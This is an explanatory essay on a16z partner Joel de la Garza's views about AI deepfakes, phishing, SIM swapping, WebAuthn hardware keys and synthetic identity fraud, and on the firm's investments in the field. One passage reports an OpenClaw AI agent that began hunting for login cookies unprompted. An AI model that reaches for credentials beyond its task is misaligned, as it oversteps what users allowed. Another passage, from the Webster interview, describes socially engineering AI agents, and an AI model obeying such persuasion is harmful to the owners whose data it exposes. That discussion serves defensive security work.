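# Joel de la Garza on AI deepfakes, phishing and social engineering

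## Joel de la Garza and the attacks he discusses

Joel de la Garza is a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), where he works on computer security investments. He has written and spoken publicly about online crime since 2019. Since 2024, much of that work has concerned generative AI, software that produces text, images and speech on request. His recurring concern is criminals who pose as a colleague, boss or relative to get money or access to a company's systems.

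De la Garza worked in security before he moved into investing. According to *Joel de la Garza*, his biography on a16z's website, he ran incident response for Deutsche Bank, handling break-ins after they were detected. From 2007 to 2013 he was Citigroup's global head of threat management and cyber intelligence. There he built what a16z describes as the first intelligence center outside the defense industry to draw on both open and closed sources. He was later chief security officer at Box, which stores files online for businesses. He joined Box after its second round of venture funding and stayed past its stock market listing. By January 2019 he was a16z's operating partner for information security, the title given for him in the podcast episode *The Business of Cybercrime* (de la Garza, Lusthaus and Winarsky, 2019).

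De la Garza has first-hand knowledge of how criminals attack banks and their staff, but he had left his post at Box by 2019, before convincing voice clones were cheap and common. So he speaks about deepfakes mostly as an investor who sees many security companies, and as a colleague of the people who protect a16z itself.

### The attacks, with one example

A case from de la Garza's *16 Steps to Securing Your Data (and Life)* (2019) introduces the main terms. Suppose a criminal sends you a message that appears to come from your sister and asks for $200.

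Social engineering is deceiving a person into giving up money, access or information, through any channel. Phishing is social engineering by mass messages that pose as a trusted sender, such as the same plea from "your sister" sent to fifty thousand addresses. In spear phishing, the criminal chooses a target and tailors the message, for example by finding your sister's name and holiday photos online and using them to write it. A deepfake is any audio, video or image made by AI to imitate a real person, such as an imitation of your sister's voice on the phone, made from recordings of her.

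A deepfake makes the sender more believable but leaves the rest of the fraud unchanged, since the criminal still needs you to send the money. That is why de la Garza's 2019 advice to text or call the sister and ask has aged fairly well. If you call the number you already have for her, you should reach her no matter how good the imitation was. He compared this check to two-factor authentication, which requires two kinds of proof to log in, such as a password and a physical device.

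The exception is a criminal who has taken over her number. This case shows the difference between authentication and identity verification, which people often confuse. Authentication means checking that whoever is logging in controls the account's credentials, while identity verification means checking that someone is the real-world person they say they are. An email service that accepts your sister's stolen password has authenticated the thief correctly, because the password was right, but it hasn't verified the thief's identity.

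In SIM swapping, a failed identity verification at a phone company leads a bank to authenticate the wrong person. The criminal contacts the victim's phone company, pretends to be the victim and persuades an employee to move the victim's number to another device. The bank then texts a login code to that number, and the criminal types it in. The attack works without any fault in the bank's software. De la Garza described it in 2019, and it was one of his reasons for preferring a hardware security key, a small device that holds a secret cryptographic key, to codes sent by text message.

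### What he thought before generative AI

In the same essay, de la Garza wrote that at the peak of his career he saw more than 20,000 breaches a year, and that over half of them resulted from phishing, which he described as someone clicking a bad link in an email or other message.

He did not name the employer or the year, and he did not define a breach. Five years later, in the podcast episode *How to Think About Foundation Models for Cybersecurity* (Lackey, de la Garza and Harris, 2024), he used the same number for incidents rather than breaches. He spoke of a large organization having "20,000 incidents a year" and guessed that half of those would make a juicy newspaper story. Security teams usually call any event that needs a response an incident, and keep "breach" for cases where an outsider got at the data. So the 2019 figure probably counts incidents at a very large company, with Citigroup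 the obvious candidate, though that is an inference. It is best read as a practitioner's memory of what his team dealt with, not as an estimate of how much crime across the economy starts with phishing.

Other figures from the time show how much the results depend on what is counted. When a16z announced its investment in Yubico, which makes the YubiKey hardware key, it cited a 2018 Verizon report for the claim that phishing played a part in 93 percent of data breaches. *Passwords Are Dead… Again* (de la Garza, 2019) attributed 81 percent of breaches to stolen passwords. These shares can overlap, because phishing is a common way to steal passwords and the same breach can be counted in both. But 93 percent is a long way from "more than half", and none of the three figures is a firm baseline for what AI has since added.

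In the November 2019 essay, de la Garza wrote that attackers take the easiest route, which had recently moved from company networks to individual people and their devices. He said this had happened because companies had built more secure software and systems, making their networks harder to break into, and because people had started to open more sensitive material, personal and professional, on their phones. He also cited a finding from Verizon's 2019 report that people are more likely to click a phishing link on a phone. He concluded that a company could not be secure if its individual workers were not, and he told readers to regard their own lives as part of what an attacker could target.

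He offered no data on the shift, so this claim rests on his experience. It fits the account in *The Business of Cybercrime*, where he and the Oxford researcher Jonathan Lusthaus discussed online crime as a large international industry with specialized jobs and nicknames that work like brands. Such an industry has good reason to target people when software gets harder to break, and to adopt any tool that makes them easier to deceive.

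Neither 2019 essay mentions generative AI or cloned voices, which counts in de la Garza's favor. More than four years before a16z announced its investment in a company that fights impersonation, he held that people were the weak point and that impersonation was the main way to exploit them.

### The record and how to read it

His later statements come in several forms, and they differ a good deal in what they can prove about his own opinion.

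The two 2019 essays are the strongest evidence of de la Garza's own views. He argued a case in them at some length, and he signed them alone, so any judgment about fingerprints or tokens in *Passwords Are Dead… Again* is his.

By January 2024 de la Garza's subject had become AI, and from then on he usually shared the byline. In *Investing in Doppel*, Lackey and de la Garza (2024) announced that a16z was backing a company that finds fake profiles and sites and gets them removed. Zane Lackey is a general partner at the firm. The post opens with a chief executive messaging an employee to ask for gift certificates, and the two partners wrote that attempts to impersonate a16z, once rare, had become an hourly problem. A co-signed post shows that de la Garza was willing to put his name to a claim, but not that he wrote the sentence or would have put it as strongly on his own. Investment posts are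 also written to explain why the firm has just spent money, and they seldom include much about doubts.

a16z's *Navigating the Impact of Generative AI on Enterprise Security* (2024) followed in April. It reports a conversation with Lackey and de la Garza, but a16z's editorial staff wrote up the answers and did not divide them between the speakers. Anything in it is a joint position, at one remove from the words either man used. The May 2024 podcast with the "20,000 incidents" remark is better evidence on this score, because a16z printed excerpts with a name and a time stamp on each. It is also a useful check on the temptation to merge the two partners. In those excerpts Lackey is the one who says that security chiefs are still working out which attacks generative AI changes and which it does not yet change much. De la Garza talks about why companies refuse to share security data, and about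 his bet that open-source models will unlock innovation.

Three co-written pieces came out in 2025. *Investing in Adaptive Security* (Lackey, de la Garza and Aubakirova, 2025) announced an investment in a company that trains staff with simulated attacks. *Breaking the Cybersecurity Kill Chain with AI* (Aubakirova, de la Garza and Lackey, 2025) followed, an essay on judging security products by the stage of an attack they interrupt. *Investing in Keycard* (Lackey, Li and colleagues, 2025) then announced an investment in a company that gives verifiable identities to AI agents, which are AI models that can take actions through other software. The essay is the closest of the three to a general statement of belief because it announces no deal, although it has three authors. *Investing in Neo* (Lackey and de la Garza, 2026) announced another investment, in a company whose software tries to tell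 whether an action on a computer came from a verified person or from an AI agent working in that person's name.

The interviews he hosted need the most care because some guests led security companies that a16z funded. In May 2024, for *Securing the Black Box* (de la Garza, Knight and colleagues, 2024), he spoke with the security chiefs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who were not there to sell a security product. More often the guest was a founder. *What DeepSeek Means for Cybersecurity* (Long, Ayrey and colleagues, 2025) collects three conversations about a Chinese reasoning model, and its warnings about deepfakes come from Brian Long, a co-founder of Adaptive Security. Less than five weeks after the episode appeared on February 28, 2025, a16z announced that it was leading Adaptive's funding round, in a post that mentions Long recording a podcast at the firm's office. In September,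 for *When Deepfakes Steal $30M* (a16z, 2025), de la Garza interviewed Kevin Tian, chief executive of Doppel, twenty months after a16z had announced its investment in the company.

The interviews de la Garza hosts show which questions and guests he thinks are worthwhile. A guest's claim counts as his view only if he endorses it in his own words, and letting it pass is not an endorsement. The same applies to other a16z material. For example, the archive at a16z's *Security* includes an episode called *The Deepfake Dilemma*, but the speakers are Martin Casado, another a16z partner, and Vijay Balasubramaniyan, so it isn't evidence of de la Garza's view.

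Most of what de la Garza has said about deepfakes and phishing dates from 2024 and 2025, and his newer interviews lean toward a different problem. In 2026 he talked with the founders of Truffle Security and Socket about AI models that break into software by themselves. a16z also lists under his name conversations with people from Microsoft and Datadog about securing AI agents.

### The commercial interest

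Several of the defenses de la Garza recommends are products of companies a16z has funded. The firm profits if those companies do well, and they do better when customers worry about impersonation.

| Company | What it sells | a16z's part |
|---|---|---|
| Doppel | Finding and removing impersonations | Led the Series A (first large funding round), January 2024 |
| Adaptive Security | Staff training with simulated attacks | Led the Series A, April 2025 |
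| Keycard | Identity for AI agents | Announced its investment, October 2025 |
| Neo | Control of AI agents on staff computers | Led the seed round, July 2026 |
| Yubico | Hardware security keys | Invested; Martin Casado took a board seat |

The sums are public for two of them. Doppel (2024) reported a $14 million round, and Long (2025) reported Adaptive's $43 million in *We've Raised $43M from a16z & the OpenAI Startup Fund*. As of November 2026, the firm's biography of de la Garza lists Adaptive Security, Socket, Doppel, Lumos, Eclypsium and Truffle Security, "and others", as companies he works closely with. It does not list Keycard, Neo or Yubico, though he co-signed the posts on Keycard and Neo. His two newest posts for the firm announce investments in doxxnet and First Person Labs.

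Yubico is the weakest of these ties today. Casado made the investment, and Yubico's *Annual Report 2025* does not list a16z among the company's ten largest shareholders at the end of 2025. The tenth-largest held 1.9 percent, so any remaining a16z stake was probably small.

a16z's financial interest does not make the advice wrong. Every a16z employee has a YubiKey, and according to Casado the firm chose them before it became a major investor. Its security team likewise tried Doppel's product on the firm's impersonators. A firm that buys products it believes in and then invests in their makers will end up honestly recommending its own holdings. De la Garza has also recommended things that earn a16z nothing, such as phoning your sister, and in 2019 he listed login tools from Duo and Google alongside the YubiKey.

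Still, a reader cannot always tell from the text that a16z has a financial interest. The April 2024 answers cite a "pressing need for solutions like Doppel" without mentioning a16z's investment in the company, announced ten weeks earlier. Both 2019 essays praise the YubiKey without discussing a16z's investment in Yubico. A standard notice beneath these posts does warn that some information comes from companies a16z has funded and that the firm has not independently verified it. That warning is especially relevant to statistics about the size of the threat, some of which a16z now publishes jointly with a company that sells protection against it, as in Doppel's *Faking a brand is easy. Making it stop is hard*.

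## How serious he thinks AI impersonation and phishing are

In four joint pieces from January 2024 to September 2025, de la Garza and his colleagues at a16z treat the threat as grave. They argue that AI has turned impersonation from a rare crime into a routine one, and that attackers can now make convincing fakes for almost nothing. The argument is spread across the four pieces, so the order of the steps below is a reconstruction.

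### The argument, step by step

In the April 2024 answers that a16z wrote up, Lackey and de la Garza said generative AI had made it easier than ever to forge a person's voice, image and writing style. They had gone further that January, writing that attackers could copy a colleague's looks, voice and speech patterns very convincingly with little or no effort. People informally rely on these traits to check who they are dealing with. Someone who has worked for the same boss for six years may notice that an email doesn't sound like her, but a good forgery removes that protection.

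A criminal who wanted to deceive a particular person used to research the target, write the message and keep up the conversation by hand. Both of the early 2024 pieces say generative AI has made this work "highly automated and scalable".

Automation changes the costs of phishing. Aubakirova and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that each additional attempt costs attackers almost nothing, while defenders pay more with every control they add. They gave no figures, but an invented example shows why this would matter. Suppose one tailored message in a thousand succeeds and each success brings in $5,000, so a message earns $5 on average. A criminal who spends an hour on each message, and values that hour at $20, loses $15 on average, so he tailors messages only for rich targets and sends everyone else something crude. If software writes the same message for a cent, he makes an average of $4.99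 on each one and can profitably send them to everybody. Spear phishing would then become as common as ordinary phishing and reach people who weren't worth the effort before.

In the April 2025 post on Adaptive Security, Lackey and colleagues wrote that a few clicks could launch thousands of deepfake personas, "indistinguishable from trusted colleagues", against entire organizations.

Forgery is the best supported of the steps. For 404 Media's *The Chinese Deepfake Software Powering Scams*, reporters obtained Haotian AI, a program that lets a caller take on someone else's face live on Microsoft Teams, WhatsApp or Zoom. Criminals can now buy such a tool instead of building one.

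The point about cost is true of messages but less true of whole frauds, because a large theft also needs bank accounts to receive the money, people to move it on before the bank freezes it, and often somebody to keep the victim talking. AI can help keep the victim talking, but it helps much less with the bank accounts.

The comparison with defenders is also a bit loose, because it sets the attacker's cost per attempt against the defender's cost per control. Some controls cost the same however many attacks arrive. A company that makes its staff phone back before paying a new account pays for one call per payment, whether criminals send ten fakes that month or ten thousand. Other costs do grow with the number of attacks, such as sorting through alerts and getting fake profiles removed, and Doppel sells the removal service.

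The post gives no example of an attack that used thousands of personas. An experiment could test the "indistinguishable" claim by playing people real and cloned voices and asking which is which, but Lackey and colleagues described no such test.

### How firmly he has put it

The wording seems to become firmer over time. In April 2024, the joint answers said impersonation "could represent" the next generation of phishing and spear phishing. A year later, the Adaptive post said such threats "aren't hypothetical".

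The post on Doppel doesn't fit this account. It came out in January 2024, before the hedged answers, and already described impersonation as "a daily occurrence" for a16z and for other industries. The most cautious of the three statements is therefore the middle one, from April 2024. It is also the only one that did not announce an investment, which may explain its caution as well as its date does. Its subject was narrower too. In January the two partners were writing about impersonation of every kind, including fake profiles, fake shops and fake product reviews, while the "could" in April was about whether this would become the next form of phishing against companies. De la Garza seems to have maintained since January 2024 that AI impersonation is common, and since April 2025, with two co-authors, that deepfaked colleagues are a present danger to companies.

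The evidence in these posts is thin. Lackey and de la Garza cited more than $2.6 billion in American losses to imposter scams in 2022. But ChatGPT, which brought generative AI to a mass audience, came out on November 30 of that year, so most of that money almost certainly went to criminals who didn't use it. Impersonation was already lucrative before AI made it easier, which is a reason to worry about what comes next, but the figure isn't evidence that AI raised the losses.

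Their other evidence was the stream of fake accounts aimed at a16z itself. This first-hand evidence deserves some weight, but they did not say how many of the fakes involved AI, and a criminal can set up a false profile of a well-known investor in five minutes with a copied photograph. The 2025 post relied instead on how worried security chiefs across industries were. Those chiefs may be right to worry, but they are also the people Adaptive sells to.

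In 2026 de la Garza made the same argument about attacks on software rather than deepfakes. In *Et Tu, Agent?*, de la Garza, Aubakirova and Lackey (2026) wrote about criminals who slip malicious code into the free components from which most software is built. They argued that such attacks used to take years of patience and now spread by themselves within days. His interviews that year also turned to AI agents. In January he discussed how to control them with Keycard's chief executive for a16z's *Keycard* (2026), and Society Speaks' *How Do You Defend Against AI That Can Hack?* (2026) is described as an August conversation about agents that find and exploit weaknesses. This change of subject doesn't mean that he has changed his mind about deepfakes.

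### The interviews with Kevin Tian and Ian Webster

The interview with Tian, Doppel's chief executive, came out on September 26, 2025 under the title *When Deepfakes Steal $30M*. According to a16z's summary, the two men discussed the rise of social engineering, deepfake fraud and Doppel's automated removal of fakes. Attackers are described in the summary as using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to scale up impersonation and phishing, but this claim is not attributed to either man.

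A fuller version of a16z's episode notes includes a "3 V's" framework for today's social engineering: volume, velocity and variety. Presumably these mean more attacks, faster attacks, and a wider range of channels such as email, text, phone and video. It is unclear from the notes who came up with the framework. Tian is the more likely source, because a summary of his separate interview with theCUBE, a technology video outlet, shows that he also discussed the growing variety of attack channels. That is only weak evidence, but the phrase should not be attributed to de la Garza.

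The $30 million theft is harder to identify, and neither version of the notes names it. The best-known candidate is the fraud against the engineering firm Arup, but Arup lost $25.6 million, so $30 million would be a loose rounding.

Tian had already appeared with de la Garza on the subject in *Cybersecurity's Past, Present, and AI-Driven Future* (McPeak, Tian and colleagues, 2024), where a16z credits Tian with the warning about deepfake campaigns. In the February 2025 episode, it credits the warning to Long, of Adaptive. Both were founders with a remedy to sell. De la Garza chose to give them the time and may well agree with everything they said, but the summaries don't record him agreeing.

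The December 2025 conversation is a better source because a transcript labels each speaker. In *Why social engineering now works on machines*, Webster and de la Garza discussed a newer kind of victim, the AI agent. Webster founded Promptfoo, a company that tests agents for security faults. A conventional program follows fixed rules, but an agent takes in requests and documents in ordinary language and works out what to do. A plausible story can sometimes lead it to do the wrong thing, much as it can with a new employee who wants to be helpful.

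Webster drew the comparison with social engineering. De la Garza found it "mind blowing" that there are now "computers that persuasion can work on". He called persuading them "emotional fuzzing", after fuzzing, in which testers feed a program odd inputs until something breaks.

How much harm a deceived agent can do depends on what its owner has connected it to. Webster said an agent is dangerous when it can take in material from outsiders, reach private data and send information out. He also thought that persuading an agent did damage mainly where the company had already got its access controls wrong.

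De la Garza's own example supports this. He described a16z's first security incident involving generative AI, in which a supplier had added a chat tool for querying customers' data. The tool refused a request that named another firm, but when someone asked for their own report, with no deception needed, it returned data belonging to the supplier's other customers. The story is good evidence that companies are connecting AI to sensitive data too carelessly, but weaker evidence that criminals are persuading AI agents to commit crimes.

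The cost argument also applies well to agents. Webster said that Promptfoo can hold 30,000 test conversations with an agent, while human testers would manage a couple of dozen. Attackers could build something similar. De la Garza predicted that AI would probably go through in one year the cycle that took cloud computing ten.

### The Arup fraud

The best-documented test of the argument about people is the early 2024 theft from Arup, a London-based design and engineering firm with more than 18,000 employees. Early reports did not name the victim. Prakash (2024), in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*, reported that Arup had confirmed the criminals used fake voices and images.

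An employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received an email that purported to come from headquarters and invited him to a video call about a "confidential transaction", according to Journal of Accountancy's *How CPAs can combat the rising threat of deepfake fraud*. He was suspicious but joined the call, where he saw and heard what seemed to be the firm's chief financial officer and other members of staff. All of them were fake, as Schneier (2024) noted in *Deepfake Fraud*.

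The call overcame his doubts, and he made 15 transfers through five Hong Kong banks, totaling 200 million Hong Kong dollars ($25.6 million). He discovered the fraud when he checked with the head office in Britain. The company began its inquiry about a week after the criminals first made contact. Arup told Prakash that the attackers had not got into any of its internal systems and that its finances were stable. The police were still investigating in May 2024.

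The Arup case supports the claim about forgery almost perfectly. An employee who distrusted an email believed a video call, and it's hard to see what else would have persuaded him to make fifteen payments. The case also confirms the Adaptive post's narrow point that deepfaked colleagues had already been used in real attacks by April 2025.

The Arup case is much weaker evidence about automation and cost. The criminals picked one company and one employee, prepared likenesses of particular people and had accounts ready at several banks. This looks like the old, laborious kind of fraud with more convincing impersonation. The employee exposed it by asking head office, and if he had asked before the first transfer, the quality of the fake would hardly have mattered. Following de la Garza's 2019 advice to contact the supposed sender some other way would have saved Arup $25.6 million.

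One case has also had to do a great deal of work. More than a year later Estrada (2025), in *Finance execs are the new targets of deepfake videos*, still opened with the Hong Kong theft. If losses on that scale had become common by then, a reporter would have had fresher ones to choose from. (Companies do hide embarrassing losses, so this is only suggestive.)

### Whether deepfake attacks are still rare

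In 2024, security chiefs and heads of fraud at some of the largest American financial institutions and media companies thought deepfakes were a small problem so far. Jason Risch, an investor at the venture firm Greylock, spoke to them for the firm's *Deepfakes and the New Era of Social Engineering*. Fraud leaders at large banks reported relatively few deepfakes. Banks could put off new checks as long as the losses stayed tolerable, and they worried that the checks would annoy honest customers more than they stopped thieves.

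Risch was looking for deepfake companies to fund, and he invited founders to write to him. That gave him a reason to exaggerate the threat, so his report that it was small is more believable.

He did describe a few serious attacks besides the Hong Kong one. A Ferrari executive took a call from someone impersonating the chief executive, grew suspicious and asked something only the real one would know. The caller soon hung up. The security company KnowBe4 hired a North Korean operative who had used AI and a stolen identity to pass interviews and background checks. The company noticed when he immediately put malicious software on his work computer. Of the three attacks, only the Hong Kong one ended in a large theft.

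The banks' reassurance is less convincing because a bank can count only the deepfakes it recognizes, and a good voice clone that gets past a call center looks like an ordinary customer in the records. Risch also found a strong consensus among the same fraud leaders that attacks would probably ramp up all at once.

By 2026 there were signs of that increase. JPMorganChase's *AI is making social engineering easier than ever* (2026), published in August, cited recent reports that criminals were attempting more attacks by phone, using cloned voices to get information and system access from employees. JPMorganChase is a large bank, the kind of institution that had been relaxed two years earlier, but it was repeating others' reports. In February, Columbia Magazine's *The Deepfake Scam Era Is Upon Us. Here’s How to Get Ready* (2026) introduced an interview with Asaf Cidon, a Columbia professor who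 studies attacks on security firms' customers, by saying that experts see both the volume and the sophistication of online attacks surging. That statement covers all online attacks, and the share involving deepfakes is unknown.

State-backed and other well-resourced hackers also use these tools. Halborn's *How AI Amplifies the Social Engineering Threat to Web3* cites a February 2026 report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, on an AI-enabled attack by the group UNC1069. Halborn, which sells security services to cryptocurrency businesses, concludes that AI is now a key tool for such groups.

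Some attempts fail. IT Brew's *An AI security company's tango with a deepfake applicant* (2026) describes a job candidate whose interviewer, Rebholz, became suspicious and asked him to go over his career history. The candidate laughed, and it became clear that something was wrong. A detection company later put the chance of face-swapping in the recorded clip at 95 percent. This case fits the cost argument better than Arup does, because criminals can afford to use fake faces badly when the fakes are cheap.

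So "rare" was a fair description in 2024 but is probably out of date now. The bankers seem to have been right that there would be a rise, but it is much less clear whether it was as sudden as they expected or how much money it has cost.

The other half of the opposing case, that ordinary deception is enough, has held up better. Elastic's *Defending against AI-fueled social engineering* quotes Verizon's 2026 breach report as finding that people are up to 40 percent more likely to fall for social engineering by text or phone than by email. A confident criminal can exploit that gap in his own voice. A cloned voice lets him impersonate a specific person, which matters most when the target knows that person and the sum is large, but it adds nothing to a fake delivery notice.

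De la Garza's colleagues at a16z crypto, the firm's cryptocurrency arm, hold a similar view. In *AI and the future of cybersecurity*, the speakers argue that AI makes existing weaknesses easier to find and exploit but does not create entirely new ones. They also discuss why "AI-powered hacking" is hard to measure. Phishing victims know how much money they lost, but usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the email. Totals built from their complaints are therefore a decent guide to how much fraud there is but a poor guide to how much of it AI caused, which is the figure de la Garza's argument depends on.

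## Proving who someone is: passwords, biometrics and hardware keys

De la Garza settled on his advice about logging in before convincing deepfakes were cheap to make. In *Passwords Are Dead… Again* (July 2019), he reviewed the usual ways of proving who you are online and found each inadequate.

Passwords fail because people have too many of them. De la Garza cited a 2015 scan of 20,000 inboxes, which found that the average user had 90 online accounts and 37 emails about forgotten passwords. Hardly anyone can memorize 90 good passwords, so people reuse them. His example was someone who uses the same password for a bank and a joke website. A bank login sells for at least $100 on the black market and nobody would pay for a login to the joke site, but a thief who breaks into the joke site also gets the bank password.

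Codes sent by text message are vulnerable to SIM swapping, in which an attacker hijacks a phone number. In November 2019, de la Garza cited a formal warning about such codes that the FBI had issued that September.

De la Garza thought biometrics, such as a face or a fingerprint, were "all too easily forged". His modest evidence was that a high-resolution photograph could get past some facial recognition software. He also cited research showing that biometrics are much less accurate for women and for people with darker skin, and he worried about thieves stealing central databases of them. A bank can't replace a customer's face the way it can replace a password. Criminals can now buy live face-swapping software, so his conclusion about forgery is better supported than when he reached it.

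### How a hardware key works

De la Garza's preferred replacement was a hardware key, or a trusted phone or laptop, using the open standard WebAuthn. He thought this combination "could be the holy grail of authentication".

Take Priya, an invented accounts clerk whose company banks at bank.example. Her login works like this:

1. When Priya registers her key, the device creates two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The private key stays in the device. The bank stores the public key next to her account, and the pair works only for the address bank.example.
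2. Each time she logs in, the bank sends a challenge, a long random number that it uses once.
3. Her browser adds the address of the page that is actually open. She touches the device, which uses the private key for that address to compute a signature covering both the challenge and the address.
4. The bank checks the signature with the public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the address is its own.

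Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but producing one requires the private key. So a thief who copies the bank's database of public keys still can't log in as anybody.

De la Garza described this as signing in once to a device that then opens every account. This is a slight simplification, because each site still runs its own login and the device uses a different key pair for each. These separate pairs make it safe to use one hardware key for every account, even though reusing one password is so dangerous.

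Suppose a criminal emails Priya about a suspicious payment, with a link to a perfect copy of the bank's login page at bank-example.help. If she used text codes, she would type in her password, the criminal's software would pass it to the real bank, and the bank would text her a code. Once she typed that in too, the criminal would be inside her account within seconds.

The hardware key stops the attack. A browser lets a page request only keys that belong to the page's own address, and Priya has none for bank-example.help, so the device signs nothing. Even if the criminal got a signature made on the fake page, it would contain the wrong address and the bank would reject it. The bank would also reject an old signature from a real login, because it answers a challenge the bank won't accept again.

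Priya might still type her password into the fake page if the bank asks for a password as well as the key. The password alone won't open her account, but the criminal will try it on other sites. That is a good reason to follow de la Garza's second tip in *16 Steps to Securing Your Data (and Life)*, which is to let a password manager create a different password for every account.

The key protects Priya even if she notices nothing wrong, and even skilled people often miss the signs of phishing. In September 2025 criminals phished developers on npm, a service for downloading free software components, with a well-written email and a convincing page at npmjs.help. In *Why You Need Phishing Resistant Authentication NOW*, Ullrich (2025) used this case to argue that any login can be phished if it leaves the user to decide which credential goes to which site. He recommended passkeys, which are WebAuthn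 key pairs usually stored on a phone or laptop instead of a separate device. He also quoted a rule from NIST, the American standards agency, that no method that relies on typing in a code counts as phishing-resistant.

By that standard, de la Garza's 2019 suggestion of Duo's app looks worse today. He listed it alongside Google's WebAuthn login for readers who wanted to use their phones, because neither depended on text messages. Both protect against SIM swapping, the attack he was trying to defeat. But if an app shows a code or asks the user to tap "approve", a fake page can relay the login just as it relays a text code, and of the two, only WebAuthn is designed to prevent that.

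### Where the key fails

De la Garza admitted that device-based login has limits. Someone can leave a device logged in and unattended, or a thief can steal the token and use it to authorize a different device. Registering again on every new phone or laptop is a nuisance. He also noted that people now keep sensitive information in the cloud, where others can reach it without the device.

A lost key may be the most serious of these problems, because the site then needs another way to let the key's owner back in. That might be an emailed link, a text code or a call to the help desk, and a criminal can attack whichever is weakest. Someone who can't forge a cryptographic signature could still use a cloned voice to fool a help desk employee who wants to help a locked-out colleague. De la Garza recommended keeping spare keys in a fireproof safe, but he put this last of his sixteen steps, under a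 heading for "the extra paranoid". This step belongs near the top, since someone with a spare key seldom needs the help desk.

Leaving old login methods in place causes similar trouble. As long as a site accepts a password alone, a fake page can leave out the passkey and show only a password box. McGinley-Stempel (2025), in *Sam Altman was wrong*, advised developers to make passkeys the default and hide the "use password instead" option behind a click, which is a sensible way to move people to passkeys but doesn't prevent this attack.

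A thief can also wait until the user logs in and then copy the login cookie, a small piece of data that the site gives the browser so the user doesn't have to log in again on every page. The copied cookie can let the thief in without the key. De la Garza came across a new version of this risk while trying OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can manage email and write its own connections to other services. In a16z's *OpenClaw* (2026), he recalled that the first "sketchy thing" his agent did was start looking for cookies, which he hadn't asked it to do.

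In the same conversation, his colleague Guido Appenzeller said that this kind of login more or less "takes phishing attacks to zero". That is about right for fake login pages if the account accepts no weaker login method, but it is too strong for phishing in general, because many phishing messages are requests for money that involve no login.

### Sam Altman's warning

In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned at the Federal Reserve of a "significant impending fraud crisis" and said AI had "fully defeated most of the ways that people authenticate, other than passwords". His warning sounds at first like de la Garza's 2019 essay. McGinley-Stempel, whose company Stytch sells login software, quoted Altman's remarks to dispute them.

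Altman and de la Garza agree about biometrics. A bank that moves money because a caller's voice matches a recording is relying on something criminals can now copy. McGinley-Stempel accepted that part of the warning too.

Altman made an exception for passwords, the method that de la Garza most wanted to retire. The exception is defensible if read literally, because the ability to imitate Priya's voice doesn't help software guess a long random password. But instead of guessing good passwords, criminals mostly trick people into typing them on fake pages, or take them from one site and try them on another. AI makes the trickery easier by writing more convincing messages.

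Altman also didn't mention the hardware key, the method de la Garza trusted most. An AI model can copy a voice from recordings, but it has nothing to copy a private key from, because the key never leaves the device. Altman did say "most", and he may have regarded such keys as another exception. McGinley-Stempel's reply, that AI has defeated logins relying on a single proof, is closer to de la Garza's position, though it is also what a company like Stytch would be expected to argue.

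McGinley-Stempel separated two uses of biometrics that de la Garza's 2019 essay did not distinguish. If a bank compares a customer's face with a picture on its own server, a criminal with a good deepfake can try from anywhere. If the customer's face only unlocks a private key stored in their phone, the criminal also needs the phone. The judgment "all too easily forged" is fair for the first use but too harsh for the second. De la Garza partly recognized this, since the hardware he approved of included the iPhone's secure chip.

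### When the request itself is false

Three weeks after the fake login page, Priya joins a video call with someone who looks and sounds exactly like her chief financial officer. He asks her to pay $400,000 to a new supplier by the end of the day. She opens the real bank site, logs in with her key and sends the money.

The company lost $400,000 even though the login worked correctly, with the right employee using the right device on the right site. The key proved Priya's identity to the bank, but she couldn't use it to verify anything about the man on the call.

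De la Garza had a different rule for this attack, "trust but verify". His example was the call or text to your sister, but the rule covers any request for money or secure information. Priya should end the video call and phone the finance chief on the number in the company directory before she pays. A number in the meeting invitation isn't reliable, because the criminal may have put it there.

De la Garza's rule needs a small update. He wrote it for emails and other digital messages, when a phone call was a good way to check them. Now an incoming call may itself be the attack, even if the voice is familiar, so a call is good evidence of who is speaking only if the person checking placed it to a number they already had.

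Confirming a request by text is less secure than calling, though de la Garza allowed either. If the criminal has also taken over the finance chief's number by SIM swapping, he can simply reply to Priya's text, but he would need a live voice clone as well to fool her on a call. For very large payments, a company could require a second employee to confirm the request independently, preferably in person. No device solves the harder problem of getting a junior clerk to hang up on someone who seems to be her boss.

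### People who don't exist

A hardware key proves that whoever is logging in holds the key registered to the account. It doesn't show who registered it, or whether the name on the account belongs to a real person. Identity verification checks those things, and de la Garza has discussed it twice with Naftali Harris, co-founder of SentiLink, which detects identity fraud.

The first conversation was about synthetic identities, invented people that criminals create from real and false data. A criminal might combine a real Social Security number with a made-up name and birth date, then apply for credit. The first lender will probably refuse, but the application can start a credit file. The criminal then takes small loans and repays them on time, sometimes for years. Once the invented person has a good credit score, the criminal borrows as much as possible and disappears.

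The summary of *Stories from the Frontlines of Synthetic Fraud* (Harris, de la Garza and Winarsky, 2019) calls these stages making, incubating and busting out the identity. It puts the cost at $1 billion to $2 billion a year but doesn't attribute the figure to Harris or de la Garza. A better login would not stop this fraud, because the criminal opened the account himself and could register a hardware key for it.

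Their second conversation, *The SSN Breach* (Smith, Harris and de la Garza, 2024), followed a leak of nearly three billion records, including a significant number of Social Security numbers. They discussed how a breach of that size happens and what people can do about it. Harris's team had obtained the stolen data and checked it. The number of records can't be the number of Americans affected, because it is several times the population of the United States.

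Such a leak is damaging because companies use the number for two incompatible purposes. They use it to identify which John Smith they are dealing with, which requires many people to know it, and as proof that the caller is John Smith, which works only if it's secret. The opening remarks at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on the subject included a call for Congress to "break the link between identification and authentication". Malone and Smith (2018) wrote in a report for NPR that the number "was never meant to be a national ID". a16z's *Very Good Security* (2018) compared it to a key that never changes and works for anyone who holds it.

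Public-key cryptography, the mathematics behind WebAuthn, could separate the two jobs. A citizen would have a public key that anyone may know and a private key that never leaves a card or phone. Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, suggested something like this after hackers took the data of 143 million Americans. He stressed in a clip from Fox News' *W.H. Looking at Alternatives to Social Security Numbers for Identification* that the government could revoke a compromised key. Somebody would still have to check that an applicant was real before issuing a key, so synthetic identities wouldn't disappear, but a good check would make them harder to create.

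Nothing supports crediting this proposal to de la Garza. a16z's description of the 2024 episode doesn't mention public keys, and his 2019 essays don't suggest them as a replacement for Social Security numbers. He proposed public keys in March 2026, but for AI agents.

### Identity for AI agents

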